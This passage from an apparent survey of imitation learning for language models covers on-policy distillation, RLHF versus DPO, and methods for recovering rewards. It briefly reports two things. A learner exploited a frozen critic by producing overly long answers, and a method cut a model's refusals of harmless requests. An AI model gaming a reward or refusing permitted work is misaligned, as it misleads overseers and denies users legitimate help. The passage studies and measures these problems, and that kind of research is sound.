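Only the demonstrated answers affect the average update, as in SFT. Chen and colleagues rejected this loss because it has no minimum, so the theorem doesn't cover SPIN as they ran it. But each round of SPIN starts with p equal to pₜ, where every pair of answers has the same weight, so its first step also points in the same direction as SFT on average. Any advantage over SFT must come later in the round, as the model begins to separate some pairs better than others.

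### A teacher for the student's own text

DAgger asks an expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. With a stronger language model as the expert, this becomes practical on a huge scale, and the teacher can supply its probability for every possible next token instead of a single action. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced a general form of the method, and researchers now often use the reverse KL divergence. The student generates text, and training minimises

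E_student[ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_T(·|s) ) ],

where π_T is the teacher's policy and s is a passage of the student's own text.

For each token the student writes, this amounts to a reward of log π_T(a|s) − log π(a|s). If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the reward is 0.69. If the teacher gives it 1% and the student 20%, the reward is −3.0. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the method with reducing the compounding errors of cloning, because the student receives corrections on its own text. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several teachers, in which the subject of the prompt determines which teacher scores the student.

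Although this method uses a reward, it is closer to copying actions than to matching results. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), each update treats the text the student has already written as fixed, so the reward for a token does not reflect the token's effect on later text. For example, a student that is bad at algebra gets no credit for starting a solution in a way that avoids algebra.

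A student trained with reverse KL is also slow to learn a token that it almost never uses. Suppose the teacher gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%, but the student gives the first only 0.1%. The reverse KL update raises that token's logit about 70 times more slowly than cloning the teacher's probabilities would. To save computation, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares only the student's 16 most likely tokens, so a good token outside that list gets no direct signal.

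DAgger's theory assumes that the expert gives good answers in every state the learner reaches. A teacher model may not, because the student can write passages that the teacher would never have produced. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes this problem as supervision that gets worse as the student's text goes on.

### Why learn a reward at all?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF often works better. Their paper is about preference data, but they argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations.

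The usual model of preferences gives the probability that people prefer answer y⁺ to y⁻ as

1 / ( 1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))) ).

The first stage of RLHF picks the reward r that makes the recorded choices most likely. The direct method, in its simplest form, replaces r(y) with log π(y) and picks the best policy, π̂. Now suppose that the available rewards are exactly the functions log π for the available policies. The first stage must then find the reward log π̂. If the second stage maximises this reward plus entropy, its objective is

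E_π[ log π̂(y) ] + H(π) = −KL(π‖π̂),

which is largest when π equals π̂. Learning a reward and then optimising it therefore leads back to the maximum-likelihood policy. Generating more answers doesn't help, because the reward model that scores them contains only information from the original choices.

In practice, the two-stage route still did better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser for both routes. In the two-stage version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and DPO trained it on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate was 10–12 points higher than direct DPO's. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the two-stage result, so extra samples alone don't seem to explain the gap.

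Their explanation is that judging an answer can be easier to learn than producing one, just as the commuter's reward was simpler than the commuter's policy. Even when the classes of rewards and policies contain equivalent functions, neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. The first stage then finds a simple reward, and the second considers only policies optimal for simple rewards. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the language model selected summaries about as well as one of equal size.

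If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing simpler. The two-stage route then gained at most about 1 point.
- They scored summaries by their overlap with a particular human-written summary, so that a perfect judge would have to know that summary and could simply copy it out. The two-stage route gained nothing.

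Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement, and a reward model that can't predict the human summary may just be a poor guide. The theory also predicts that the gap closes with enough data, but it stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes in the experiment.

### Recovering rewards in 2025 and 2026

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations using only eight features of an answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. A critic learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers by these features, and the reward is the logarithm of the critic's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. Training alternates between the critic and the model, as in GAIL.

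They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and children. The table gives win rates against the original model, with another language model as the judge:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The demonstrations therefore contained useful information that SFT alone had not extracted. Maximising a simple reward for helpfulness and harmlessness after SFT gave 73.8%, worse than stopping at SFT. The learned reward's advantage did not carry over to a second model family, where PARED after SFT won 61.8% and the simple reward won 75.9%.

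When the researchers stopped updating the critic, the learner's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The critic had given length a positive weight because this helped separate the demonstrations from the original model's answers. By the end, it scored the learner's answers above the demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons, but the win rate was only 58.1%. Anyone who took the frozen weights to be the demonstrator's goals would have concluded that the demonstrator wanted very long answers.

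In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the reward as a computer program, and improve the program by evolutionary search until it explains the demonstrations. They tested the method on simulated robots, simple worlds with written instructions, and phone tasks. A person can inspect the program for obvious mistakes, but other programs may explain the same demonstrations.

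Researchers also try to recover rewards from models that have already been trained. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model after RLHF, π_E, with the model before it, π₀. If RLHF maximised a reward R minus a penalty of β KL(π‖π₀), then

R(x, y) = β log( π_E(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + c(x),

where c(x) can be any function of the prompt. They train a network to pick out the one answer from π_E among four from π₀, and use its scores as the reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then used the recovered reward to find and penalise features associated with bad behaviour, and cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. This requires a set of known examples of the bad behaviour, so it may miss problems that nobody has noticed.

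### Is the recovered reward the model's goal?

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same model and don't claim to recover the one used in training. Because c(x) in the formula is arbitrary, a score of 5 for refusing a dangerous request and 2 for solving an equation doesn't mean that the model gives more weight to refusing. The reward also describes only what changed during RLHF. If the earlier model was already just as polite, politeness gets no reward, however consistently polite the final model is.

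Rewards for single tokens are even less certain. Each passage of text has only one possible history, so potential shaping can move reward freely between the tokens of an answer. Without discounting, the maximum-entropy policy is the same whether a total reward of 1 is placed on the first token, placed on the last, or split evenly among all of them. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state helped for some driving tasks, but it doesn't help here because the next state already contains the chosen token.

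Beigi and colleagues checked their recovered rewards by training new models on them and comparing these with the original models. The new models won 45.8–49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. But training on the reward β log(π_E/π₀) would exactly reproduce any trained model, including one that had memorised its answers and pursued no goal. Stronger evidence would come from testing models in new situations where rewards that fit equally well predict different behaviour.
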